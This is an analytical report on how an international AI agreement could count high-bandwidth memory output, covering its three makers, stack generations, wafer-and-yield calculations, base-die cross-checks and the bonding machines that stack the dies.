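# Counting high-bandwidth memory output through its few makers and their stacking machines

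## What high-bandwidth memory is, who makes it, and why an agreement might count it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as a small stack of chips and placed right beside a processor. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013 after working on the design with the American chip company AMD. It went into a video-gaming processor in 2015 and into Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2016. Today nearly every accelerator, a processor built for AI work, uses HBM. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by the chip analysts Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), reports that all the leading accelerators for training and running generative AI use it.

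Almost all high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. This interests people who want governments to limit AI hardware by treaty, because a limit requires counting the hardware, and a part with only three makers looks easy to count. How easy it is depends first on what the part is and how it is made.

HBM is built from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of phones, laptops and servers. A factory makes DRAM circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. In an HBM stack, these dies sit on top of a single base die, usually 8, 12 or 16 high, rather than side by side on a circuit board as in an ordinary memory module. The base die controls the flow of data, power and signals between the memory and the processor, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026). Copper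 connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run vertically through the dies. An SK Hynix stack of the newest generation has more than 20,000 TSVs and is 775 micrometres tall, about the thickness of a bare wafer.

One accelerator carries several stacks. The chip-teardown firm TechInsights opened an Nvidia Hopper processor for its *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* and found six stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) each in a package about 58 by 55 millimetres.

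Accelerators need this arrangement because they calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Language models run into it constantly because, to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the accelerator must read from HBM both the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a stored record of the conversation so far. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 GB and reads about 3 terabytes (TB) a second. If a model filled the whole memory, reading it once would take about 27 milliseconds, which would limit a single conversation to about 37 tokens a second however fast the processor was. Operators serve many conversations at once so that they can share each reading of the weights, but the accelerator must also read a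 separate record for each conversation.

The stack has to sit close to the processor because of the wiring. More than a thousand wires connect one recent stack to its processor, and a circuit board cannot hold wires packed that densely. Both parts therefore sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. Memory can use only two of the processor's four edges, since the other two carry connections to the outside, so designers stack memory chips vertically to fit more into the limited space.

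### From wafer to accelerator

The same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, and the first manufacturing steps are the same for both. The steps begin to differ when the TSVs are made. Etching machines cut narrow holes into the HBM wafer, and deposition and plating machines fill them with copper. Workers then fix the wafer to a temporary carrier, grind it thin from the back and etch it again until the copper shows. More plating adds tiny metal bumps to both faces. The top die of each stack skips much of this because it needs no TSVs and has bumps on only one face. It also stays thicker so that it survives handling.

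These TSV machines are the main equipment a DRAM line must add to make HBM. Patel and colleagues explain that this is why the industry now quotes HBM capacity as the number of wafers a month that can receive TSVs. The vias also take up space on the die. An SK Hynix HBM3 die stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for the company's comparable DDR4 die, so a wafer of HBM holds far fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary memory.

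A machine called a bonder then stacks and joins the dies, which it must align to within a few micrometres or better. Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and join each layer with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts the bumps of a whole batch at once and then injects a liquid that hardens around them. Taller stacks accumulate more defects, and a single bad layer can spoil a stack, so SK Hynix tests each stack before packaging, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of the company's talk at an annual chip conference.

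The finished stack then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it on the interposer with the processor. For the main AI chips, that plant belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes the processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

So for a time the memory is a separate product, shipped from one company to another. The United States relied on this in December 2024, when it restricted exports of loose HBM stacks to China, as AI Frontiers describes. A treaty inspector could count stacks at the same stage, when each is still a separate object with one base die and has already been tested by its maker. Packaging then makes the stack a fixed part of an accelerator, and the memory accounts for about half of the accelerator's production cost.

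### Four generations

A stack's capacity in gigabytes is the number of DRAM dies times the gigabits in each die, divided by eight. Its bandwidth, the amount of data it can move in a second, is the number of data lines times the speed of each line, also divided by eight. When SK hynix (2020) began mass production of HBM2E, each stack had eight 16-gigabit dies and 1,024 lines running at 3.6 gigabits a second, giving it a capacity of 16 GB and a bandwidth of 460 GB a second.

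The standards body JEDEC sets the outline of each main generation. It published HBM3 in January 2022 and HBM4, which doubled the data lines to 2,048, in April 2025. For HBM3E, which came between them, the table uses the SK Hynix specifications in *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E* (Shilov, 2024). The HBM4 products are the ones Samsung announced in February 2026 with its first commercial shipments (Samsung, 2026).

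| Generation | DRAM dies per stack | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 8 | 16 GB | 460 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 4, 8 or 12 | 8, 16 or 24 GB with the first, 16-gigabit dies | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 8 or 12 | 24 or 36 GB | 1.18 TB/s |
| HBM4, standard | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | up to 64 GB | up to 2 TB/s |
| HBM4, Samsung's first products | 12 | 24 to 36 GB | up to 3.3 TB/s |

Anyone counting HBM has to choose a unit, because the three quantities in the table do not change in proportion. A stack of HBM2E held 16 GB and a tall stack of HBM3E holds 36 GB, so a treaty limit written in stacks would have allowed more than twice as much memory in the later generation without being amended. Capacity also varies within a generation. Samsung's HBM4 starts at 24 GB, with a 16-layer, 48 GB version planned, and SK Hynix already has 16-layer HBM4 in qualification, the trials that come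 before volume production.

Bandwidth is even less fixed. Samsung runs its HBM4 lines at 11.7 gigabits a second, where the standard asks for 8, and Micron gives more than 2.8 TB a second for its HBM4. SK Hynix's conference slides list HBM3 at 717 GB a second, below the standard's 819. Gigabytes look like the better unit for a count, because the number of dies in a stack and the gigabits in each are physical facts, while its speed depends partly on how fast somebody chooses to run it. A counter would still need to know which dies went into which stacks.

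### The makers' shares and their factories

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier the shares were 64, 15 and 21 percent. Most of Samsung's gain came in a single quarter, when its share rose from 21 to 33 percent. An inspectorate that had planned its staffing around SK Hynix in 2025 would have had to revise that plan a year later.

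These are shares of revenue, and Lapedus reports the same series in terms of sales in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. Shares of revenue can differ from shares of output. If SK Hynix charged 20 percent more per gigabyte than its two rivals, its half of the revenue would be only about 45 percent of the gigabytes. Counterpoint's analysts wrote, in commentary carried by the trading platform Webull, that HBM prices that quarter were lower than a year earlier, mainly because older HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 came late.

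AI Frontiers counts HBM production in wafers and puts the three companies' share at 97 percent as of February 2026. The remaining 3 percent does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures, which have no row for a fourth maker. Both could be right, since a latecomer with old designs and many failed dies would use up wafers but earn little from them. The most likely fourth maker is CXMT, a Chinese company that already has 10 percent of the overall DRAM market. The market-research firm TrendForce tracks HBM output and TSV capacity, and its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) ranks the top suppliers in the same order, with SK Hynix leading, Samsung rising fast and Micron steady. A treaty would need totals in gigabytes or stacks, which none of the published percentages provide.

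*High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the American research organisation RAND, places the critical manufacturing in "a handful of facilities in East Asia". SK Hynix's are mainly at Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea. The company opened a new Cheongju factory, M15X, ahead of schedule in 2025 and planned to make more HBM there in 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported. It is also adding a packaging and testing plant in Cheongju, P&T7, which it expects to be fully operating by the end of 2027. The plant will be its fifth production site in the city, with about 150,000 square metres of cleanroom, according to TrendForce.

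Samsung's HBM lines are harder to locate. Samsung has chip campuses in South Korea at Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Giheung, but these make many products besides HBM. Envisioning's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a brief technology profile and not a strong source, puts an HBM4 line at Pyeongtaek. Micron has or is preparing factories in the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Singapore and India, but these are for all its memory, not only HBM. It expects its packaging plant in Singapore to add HBM capacity, according to Herald Business' *World's third-largest memory chip maker reports fiscal Q3 2026 earnings*.

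HBM production is also spreading to new locations. SK Hynix broke ground on a packaging plant in Indiana in April 2026 and aims for full operation in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026). A packaging plant stacks dies made elsewhere. If those dies come from Korea, they will cross the Pacific before they are stacked, and a count that covered only finished stacks in Korea would miss them. The three companies therefore have more than three sites to count, but a list of those sites would still fit on one page.

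### The argument from concentration

An AI agreement might count HBM because inspectors would have few places to watch. Three companies make nearly all of it, and a few vendors supply the machines that stack it. One of those vendors, Hanmi of South Korea, had what Patel and colleagues called a near monopoly in 2025.

Two groups have proposed a version of this. The first works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. The treaty would require monitoring of AI chip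 production from fabrication onward, including HBM. It would also let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, and enforcing that cap would require a count of output.

In their notes to that article, Scher and colleagues write that HBM "is dominated by two or three companies". The range reflects Micron's late start in supplying Nvidia, a business SK Hynix and Samsung had dominated until then. They argue that the whole supply chain "would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", and suggest HBM production as one place to start. They caution, however, that China is developing its own chip supply chain.

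The second group is the Existential Risk Observatory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which parts of such a treaty inspectors could enforce. They note that only three firms produce HBM, that TSMC dominates advanced packaging and makes almost all advanced processor dies, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines those dies require. They conclude that "this concentration makes production monitoring feasible". They think that if monitoring failed, governments could stop all production of new AI chips, because so few plants exist. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems of sending inspectors into those plants.

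Both groups are writing about the supply chain as a whole. They list HBM as one item among several, and they want to follow the finished accelerator from its fabrication to a monitored data centre. Neither tries to show that memory is easier to count than arithmetic, the operations per second (FLOP/s) by which accelerators are usually rated. If the only aim were to monitor as few companies as possible, their evidence would favour counting processors at TSMC, which makes most advanced processor dies, over counting memory, which has three makers.

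Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity mainly by arithmetic speed, in H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations a second. They write that HBM and other chip features "matter less than the number of operations per second". Memory is a second limit, so a group of chips falls under the treaty's rules if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. The memory of 16 H100s is 1,280 GB, or roughly 36 tall HBM3E stacks. They added the memory limit to stop violators from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters, not for ease of counting.

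Knowing who makes HBM is different from knowing how much of it they make. Market analysts have known the three makers for years and follow them every quarter. Yet the third-quarter 2025 shares that Lapedus took from Counterpoint, 57 percent for SK Hynix and 22 percent for Samsung, are 56 and 23 percent in Counterpoint Research's current figures. The one-point correction is small, and inspectors inside the factories would see far more than analysts outside them. But having few makers does not by itself show how large the error in a count of their output would be.

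## Counting from wafers, dies and yields

The size of that error depends on what inspectors count and where in production they count it. A factory's output starts as wafers and becomes dies and then stacks. A finished stack has a capacity, a bandwidth and a price. Inspectors can calculate any of these quantities from another, but most of the conversions need further information, some of which the makers keep secret.

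### Choosing what to count

The table lists the other information inspectors would need to convert each unit into gigabytes. Front-end yield is the share of DRAM dies on a wafer that work, and stacking yield is the share of assembled stacks that work.

| Unit | Still needed to get gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Wafers with TSVs | Dies per wafer, front-end yield, stacking yield, gigabits per die |
| Working DRAM dies | Stacking yield, gigabits per die |
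| Finished, tested stacks | Dies per stack, gigabits per die |
| Total bandwidth | Lines per stack, speed of each line, capacity of each stack |
| Dollars of sales | Price per gigabit in each contract |

Dollar figures are the easiest to find but the worst for counting HBM output, because the price changes so much. TrendForce told an audience in Seoul that HBM would rise from $1.67 a gigabit to $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. A billion dollars would buy about 2.1 million stacks of 36 GB at the first price and 0.9 million at the second. Knowing the generation helps only a little, since the forecast for HBM4 alone runs from $3 to $5.50. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, attributes the expected rise to demand for Nvidia's Rubin platform, HBM4's higher production costs and long-term contracts that tie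 up DRAM capacity, none of which changes how much memory a stack holds.

The same problem affects bandwidth, but less. Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits a second per data line and is rated for up to 13, so the same stack could count as 3.0 or 3.3 TB a second.

A count of finished stacks is the easiest to convert into dies and gigabytes because it requires no estimate of how many dies or stacks failed during production. If each stack is labeled with its generation and height, an inspector can work out how many DRAM dies and base dies it contains and, in most cases, how many gigabytes it holds.

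The label has to give both the generation and the height of the stack. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Samples HBM4E With 48 GB Capacity and 16 Gbps* lists 12-high stacks of 36 GB in HBM3E and 48 GB in HBM4E, and a 16-high HBM4 stack of 48 GB. Even together, generation and height may not determine the capacity. Samsung offers HBM4 from 24 to 36 GB and mentions only 12-layer stacking for that range. The 24 GB product probably has eight layers of the same die as the 36 GB one, but if it has 12, its dies must be smaller. The label should also give the gigabits per die so that an inspector doesn't have to guess.

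Dies are easy to confuse with stacks. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. It assumes that each accelerator uses eight stacks and that 70 percent of the packaged accelerators work. Since 7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 is 612,500, the estimate works only if the 7 million are stacks. If they were dies, at eight to a stack, they would fill 875,000 stacks and yield about 77,000 working accelerators, roughly an eighth of the estimate. AI Frontiers probably means stacks, because 7 million dies, at around 500 a wafer, would need only a little more than a thousand wafers a month.

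The article is similarly inconsistent about the Samsung memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American export restrictions of December 2024. It counts 7 million "chips" bought in the last month and 6 million "stacks" bought earlier, and calculates that these were enough for about 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C accelerators. That result comes from dividing 13 million by eight stacks per accelerator, so "chips" here also means stacks. This time the calculation leaves out the 70 percent yield, which would have reduced the result to 1.1 million.

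In another example, 卜's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, relays a figure that one HBM chip takes up as much wafer as 3 GB of DDR5, the current standard type of ordinary DRAM. That figure is about right for one *gigabyte* of HBM, but it can't be right for a chip, since a single 24-gigabit die already holds 3 GB. An agreement would have to define its unit in the text and require every declaration to use it.

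### From wafers to stacks

Without access to finished stacks, an outsider has to start from wafers. The calculation is

stacks = TSV wafers × dies per wafer × front-end yield ÷ DRAM dies per stack × stacking yield

Suppose a maker processes 100,000 wafers a month with 500 dies on each, and 75 percent of the dies work. That gives 50 million dies, of which 37.5 million are good. At twelve dies per stack, those are enough for 3.125 million stacks. Each stack needs twelve bonds, because the lowest DRAM die also has to join the base die. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, all twelve succeed in 0.99¹², or 88.6 percent, of stacks. The maker therefore produces about 2.8 million good stacks a month.

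With a front-end yield of 65 percent, the estimate falls to 2.4 million stacks a month, and with 85 percent it rises to 3.1 million. An inspector who knew the front-end yield to within ten percentage points, and every other input exactly, could therefore still be wrong by 13 percent in either direction. For 36 GB stacks, that error is about 13 million GB a month, as much memory as about 166,000 H100s have.

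The bonds matter because their success rates multiply. Patel and colleagues illustrate this with the same 99 percent and correctly get 92 percent for eight bonds. For twelve they give 87 percent, which should be 88.6. A small change in the success rate of each bond has a large effect. At 98 percent, only 78.5 percent of 12-high stacks and 72 percent of 16-high stacks survive.

This model is overly simple, as Patel and colleagues say. It assumes that each bond has the same chance of failing, regardless of the others, but small faults add up as a stack grows. Several layers may each be slightly uneven but within tolerance, and together tilt the layers above them too far. The model probably also suits Samsung and Micron better than SK Hynix, whose batch process could spoil many bonds in one bad run.

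The formula also assumes that makers find the bad dies before stacking, which they have little choice but to do. At a front-end yield of 75 percent, only about 3 in 100 twelve-die stacks made from untested dies would have no bad ones.

### Taller and shorter stacks

Changing the stack height affects the number of stacks far more than the amount of memory. The next table uses the same 100,000 wafers and the same 75 percent and 99 percent figures, with 24 gigabits per die.

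| DRAM dies per stack | Stacking yield | Good stacks a month | Gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 4.3 million | 104 million |
| 12 | 88.6% | 2.8 million | 100 million |
| 16 | 85.1% | 2.0 million | 96 million |

Samsung and SK Hynix plan to send Nvidia more 8-high HBM4 and less 12-high in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026), which relays Korean press reports. A line that switched completely from 12-high to 8-high would produce 56 percent more stacks but only 4 percent more memory. Inspectors should therefore count stacks but total their capacity in gigabytes.

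The phrase "TSV wafers" can cause a smaller error. The top die has no TSVs, so only eleven of the dies in a 12-high stack come from TSV wafers. If the 100,000 wafers in the example include only those with TSVs, the number of dies should be divided by eleven rather than twelve, which raises the output by 9 percent to 3.0 million stacks. For 8-high stacks, the correction is 14 percent. Press reports of "HBM wafers" rarely make clear whether they include the wafers for top dies.

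### Replacing the assumptions with reported figures

The example used round numbers. How well can an outsider do with published ones?

The trade press reports wafer capacity more often than any other input. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* gives TrendForce's forecasts for 2024. For 2025, TrendForce put SK Hynix at 150,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) describes a reported plan to increase Samsung's capacity by about 47 percent, to 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026, which implies about 170,000 in 2025. The other figures come from TrendForce's September 2026 report on Micron.

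| Wafers a month | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, forecast | 130,000 | 120,000–125,000 | 20,000 |
| 2025 | about 170,000 | 150,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| 2026, September estimates | 150,000–200,000 | 150,000–200,000 | about 100,000 by year-end |

The 2026 ranges for the two Korean companies are wide, and other reports don't narrow them much. One newspaper cited by TrendForce said Samsung was processing about 150,000 wafers a month for HBM. Industry estimates in the Wallstreetcn article put its 2026 average at about 180,000, which is 20 percent higher, even though wafer count is the best-documented input in the formula. Those estimates have Samsung reaching 250,000 in 2027, while the earlier report expected that level by the end of 2026.

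Some of the disagreement may come from mixing capacity with output. TrendForce gives Micron's 2025 capacity as 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but the original story in the Korean newspaper ETNews, *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026), uses the word for production volume.

The three makers' 2026 figures add up to between 350,000 and 500,000 wafers a month, depending on how far Micron has got, and two other numbers suggest that this is roughly right. A Samsung executive quoted in the Wallstreetcn article puts HBM at about 20 percent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity. TrendForce, again relaying press reports, equates 900,000 wafers a month with nearly 40 percent of world DRAM output, which implies a world total of about 2.25 million. Twenty percent of that is 450,000, within that range. The agreement is reassuring, though all these figures circulate among the same few newspapers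 and analysts.

Makers don't publish dies per wafer, but die size gives a fair estimate. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die covers 100 square millimetres. About 640 whole dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring the cutting lanes between them. At the same density, a 24-gigabit die would cover 150 square millimetres, and about 417 would fit. Newer processes pack memory more tightly, and 500 dies a wafer would correspond to a 24-gigabit die of about 126 square millimetres. Assuming 500 dies a wafer is therefore reasonable but rough for recent HBM.

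Die sizes also change. Samsung enlarged the DRAM die in HBM4 to make it more stable, and so gets fewer dies from each wafer, according to Chen's industry forum post *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%*. An inspector using the old die size would overcount. Opening one finished stack and measuring a die is enough to correct this, so it is a much easier problem than yield.

### Yields move quickly, and reports of them are ambiguous

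Front-end yield can change quickly. In tests, Samsung's current DRAM process for HBM4, called 1c, produced less than 30 percent working dies in 2024 and 50 to 70 percent by June 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 1c DRAM Yields Reportedly Reach up to 70%* (2025). The yield had passed 80 percent by early 2026, according to *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) in ETNews. A count for early 2026 that used the 2024 yield would have understated output by more than half.

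The same ETNews story, from 21 July 2026, puts the yield of finished HBM4 at about 70 percent. Less than three weeks later, *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) reported almost 80 percent. Either Samsung improved very fast or the two figures measure different things.

"HBM4 yield" might mean stacking yield alone, or it might mean the share of all dies on the wafer that end up in a working stack, which combines front-end and stacking yield. Samsung reportedly gives 75,000 wafers a month to HBM4, with 500 dies per wafer and twelve dies per stack. If a published yield of 80 percent covers stacking alone, and front-end yield is also 80 percent, Samsung makes 2.0 million stacks a month. If the published figure covers both stages, it makes 2.5 million, or 25 percent more.

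The figures could fit either reading. If the combined yield is nearly 80 percent and the front-end yield is still only a little above 80, almost no stacks can fail, which is hard to believe. But if the front-end yield has since risen to 90 percent, a combined 80 percent needs a stacking yield of only 89 percent, close to the one in the worked example. If 80 percent is instead the yield of stacking alone, each of the twelve bonds succeeds about 98.2 percent of the time, which is also believable.

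Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) allows a rough estimate of HBM yield despite the secrecy. It puts the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at three to one, meaning that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity. If SK Hynix's HBM3 and DDR4 are a fair guide, the lower density of HBM dies explains a factor of 1.85. Failed dies and failed stacks would have to explain most of the remaining factor of 1.6. If 90 percent of ordinary DRAM dies work, the combined yield of HBM would then be about 56 percent. The worked example assumed 66 percent, so its 2.8 million stacks would drop to 2.3 million. This estimate is crude because it mixes two companies and several generations of memory, but it suggests that the example's assumptions are somewhat generous.

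### Why capacity is only a ceiling

According to Patel and colleagues, TSV machines are the main bottleneck when makers convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM by adding TSV and bumping machines. Counting the TSV machines therefore shows how many wafers a maker *could* turn into HBM.

TSV capacity doesn't show how many wafers a maker actually turns into HBM. A converted line shares its earlier steps with ordinary DRAM, so the maker can choose each month how many wafers go on to get TSVs. The customer also may not have approved the product yet. In late 2025, after Nvidia had raised its requirements for HBM4 and the makers had to submit new samples, TrendForce named yield and customer certification as the limits on near-term supply. And when capacity is growing as quickly as Micron's, the output of finished stacks lags behind the number of wafers entering production. TrendForce's quarterly reports,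 including the one from August 2026, list HBM output and TSV capacity separately for each supplier, but only paying customers can see the figures.

TrendForce expected the industry to ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, according to its memory-price service DRAMeXchange. With the worked example's yields and 24-gigabit dies, every 100,000 wafers a month produce 9.6 billion gigabits a year, so 30 billion would take about 313,000 wafers a month. The three makers' reported capacity would produce between 34 and 48 billion. That is higher than the forecast, as expected, because capacity sets an upper limit on output. Part of the difference may be because the forecast is old. TrendForce then expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the second half of 2026, while its August report still described HBM3E as dominant.

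### Why the makers keep yields secret

None of the three companies publishes its HBM yields. Micron promised in December 2025 that its HBM4 would ramp up "with high yields". Samsung announced "stable yields" when it began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, but later press reports put its yield around that time at about 60 percent, so "stable" was little help in estimating the figure. The July ETNews story had no specific figure for SK Hynix, the market leader.

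The makers have commercial reasons to keep yield secret. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so yield largely determines the cost of each good stack. ETNews expected it to determine the three companies' profits in the second half of 2026. A customer who knew a maker's yield could estimate its margin and bargain accordingly, and a rival could see how far ahead or behind it was. Yield also reflects design. Dies high in a stack draw their power up through the TSVs, and Patel and colleagues describe the layout of those TSVs as proprietary and a main difference between the makers. They think this makes front-end yield a bigger problem than stacking yield. In HBM3E, SK Hynix increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold and cut the voltage loss on one supply line by up to 75 percent.

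So yield, the number an inspectorate most needs for a wafer count, is among those the makers most want to protect. The makers know their own yields and output. By December 2025, for example, Micron had agreed price and volume with its customers for its entire 2026 supply. If an agreement counted tested stacks, inspectors would not need to ask for yields unless they wanted to check that count against the wafers, for instance to see whether a maker was writing off good stacks as scrap.

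### The base die as a second count

Each stack has one base die whatever its height, so inspectors can also estimate output from the number of base dies used, without knowing the number of DRAM wafers or the DRAM's front-end yield. If a maker uses a million base dies in a month and between 80 and 90 percent of its stacks work, it has made between 800,000 and 900,000 good stacks. The error is about 6 percent either way, less than half the error caused by ten points of uncertainty in front-end yield.

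Each count is also a check on the other. The maker in the worked example would use 37.5 million good DRAM dies and 3.125 million base dies, or twelve DRAM dies for each base die. If it declared 8-high stacks, the same DRAM would require 4.7 million base dies. A shortage of base dies would show that the declared stack height or DRAM count was wrong.

The check is most useful when a company other than the memory maker produces the base die, because that company has its own production and shipping records. This varies by maker and generation. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E and moved to TSMC for HBM4, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). SK hynix confirms the switch in its account of TSMC's 2026 technology symposium. Samsung makes its base dies in its own foundry. Micron makes the HBM4 base die itself but will go to TSMC for HBM4E,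 as Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules* also reports.

| Memory maker | Base die for HBM4 | Base die for HBM4E, as expected |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | TSMC | TSMC, possibly Intel for part |
| Samsung | Samsung's own foundry | Samsung's own foundry |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC |

Intel's part is uncertain because the claim comes from a report in Herald Business, and SK Hynix responded that "some of the reports are not true" without specifying which.

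In 2026, an outside foundry's records could confirm the HBM4 output of one of the three makers, but none of the output of HBM3E, which still dominates the market. For HBM4E, TSMC's records could cover two makers, and inspectors would want to visit TSMC anyway for its processor dies.

The base-die count can go wrong even where it applies. A maker could stockpile base dies and use them later, so inspectors would have to track inventories as well as deliveries. SK Hynix is also developing a stacked flash memory, high-bandwidth flash, with its own base die, so a foundry would have to record the two products separately. Waste is less of a worry. Herald Business estimates that a TSMC base die for HBM4 could cost three to four times as much as one of SK Hynix's DRAM dies, so SK Hynix has good reason to keep track of every base die.

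Samsung is harder to check because its memory and foundry businesses belong to the same company, which could match a false declaration of stacks with a false declaration of base dies. For Samsung's third of the market, a base-die count would therefore not be independent evidence.

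## Counting from bonding machines

Every DRAM die in a stack has to pass through a bonder, so a maker's bonders set another upper limit on its output. This limit depends on the number of machines, the number of dies each can place in an hour and the hours it runs, so calculating it doesn't require a wafer count or front-end yield. Press reports of orders give a rough idea of the number of machines. Speed is harder to estimate, because the same machine can work at different rates in different factories.

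### How a bonder builds a stack

The factory builds each stack on an uncut wafer of base dies, using DRAM dies from wafers it has already tested, cut up and mounted on tape. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 paper by Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues at the equipment maker Kulicke and Soffa, divides the bonding cycle into phases. A pick tool lifts a die off the tape and passes it to the bond head, a block that can heat and cool very quickly. The machine aligns the die with its target spot using one camera that points up at the die and another that points down at the spot. The head descends, slows just before contact, then presses the die down and heats it to about 280°C, which melts the solder on its bumps. The head cools until the solder solidifies, then releases the die and returns for the next one.

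Heating and cooling the head takes much of the bonding time. Samsung and Micron use dies that already carry a film, which flows into the gap between the layers and hardens while the head presses. The head can't be hotter than about 80°C when it picks up a die, because the film could melt onto the pick tool. It therefore has to heat up and cool down by about 200 degrees for every die. Colosimo and colleagues timed a swing from 60°C to 280°C and back at about 4 seconds, including a one-second hold at the top. A swing that started from 160°C took about 2.5 seconds.

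SK Hynix melts all the joints at once, after the dies are in place. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 paper by its engineers Lee, Park and colleagues, describes the method for a stack of eight DRAM dies. The machine dips each die's bumps in flux, a sticky chemical that cleans the solder, and sets the die in place without pressing. Because no die has to withstand pressure, the stack can have more bumps, and the extra metal carries heat away. In the engineers' test, the memory ran 14°C cooler than a stack made with film.

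The weakness of this method is warping. A bent die may not touch the one below it when the solder melts, and Lee and colleagues got reliable joints only when dies bent by no more than 20 micrometres either way. They widened the tolerance to 30 micrometres by placing one layer across the whole wafer before starting the next, instead of finishing one stack at a time. This mixes dies with different bends in each stack, whereas finishing stacks one by one groups dies with the same bend, because neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to bend the same way.

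This order slightly affects the count. Their base die measured 10.8 by 9.8 millimetres, and about 600 fit on a wafer. With eight layers, the machine makes about 4,800 placements before the wafer holds a single complete stack. A counter reading taken partway through a wafer would therefore include thousands of dies that are not yet in a finished stack.

### Why one machine gives different output at different makers

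Patel and colleagues say SK Hynix avoided thermocompression bonding, yet the company buys machines that vendors sell as thermocompression (TC) bonders. Both can be true if SK Hynix uses the machines mainly to place dies accurately and does most of the joining in an oven. Hanmi, the largest vendor, has bonder technology for both processes.

The 2014 timings give a rough idea of how much the process affects speed. Colosimo and colleagues allowed 1.2 seconds for a very fast machine's movements. Heating and cooling the film adds 4 seconds, for a total of 5.2 seconds per die. If the machine instead dips the die in flux and does no melting, that adds only 0.4 seconds, for a total of 1.6. A head that only places dies would then be about three times as fast as one that also joins them through film. The true difference is probably smaller, because a film machine can release the die before it has cooled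 completely, and because aligning HBM dies carefully enough takes longer than 1.2 seconds allows.

Recent sources agree that film methods are slower than SK Hynix's method, but they give no ratio. Eitan, in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, lists lower throughput and higher cost as drawbacks of film. He works for ASMPT of Singapore, which sells bonders for HBM, but an analyst at the market-research firm Yole reports the same difference. Her or his presentation, *Heterogeneous integration at scale* (Saroha, 2026), rates film methods as low in productivity and SK Hynix's method as high. An inspectorate that assumed the same bonding speed for all three makers would probably set Samsung's and Micron's limits too high, or SK Hynix's too low.

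### Who sells the machines

The most recent full set of market shares comes from TechInsights and covers the first three quarters of 2025. Hanmi itself publicised the figures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million and share of 71.2 percent imply a total market of about $348 million, which is the basis for the other vendors' sales in the table. The customer information comes from an earlier TrendForce report on the makers' supply chains and from TrendForce's later coverage.

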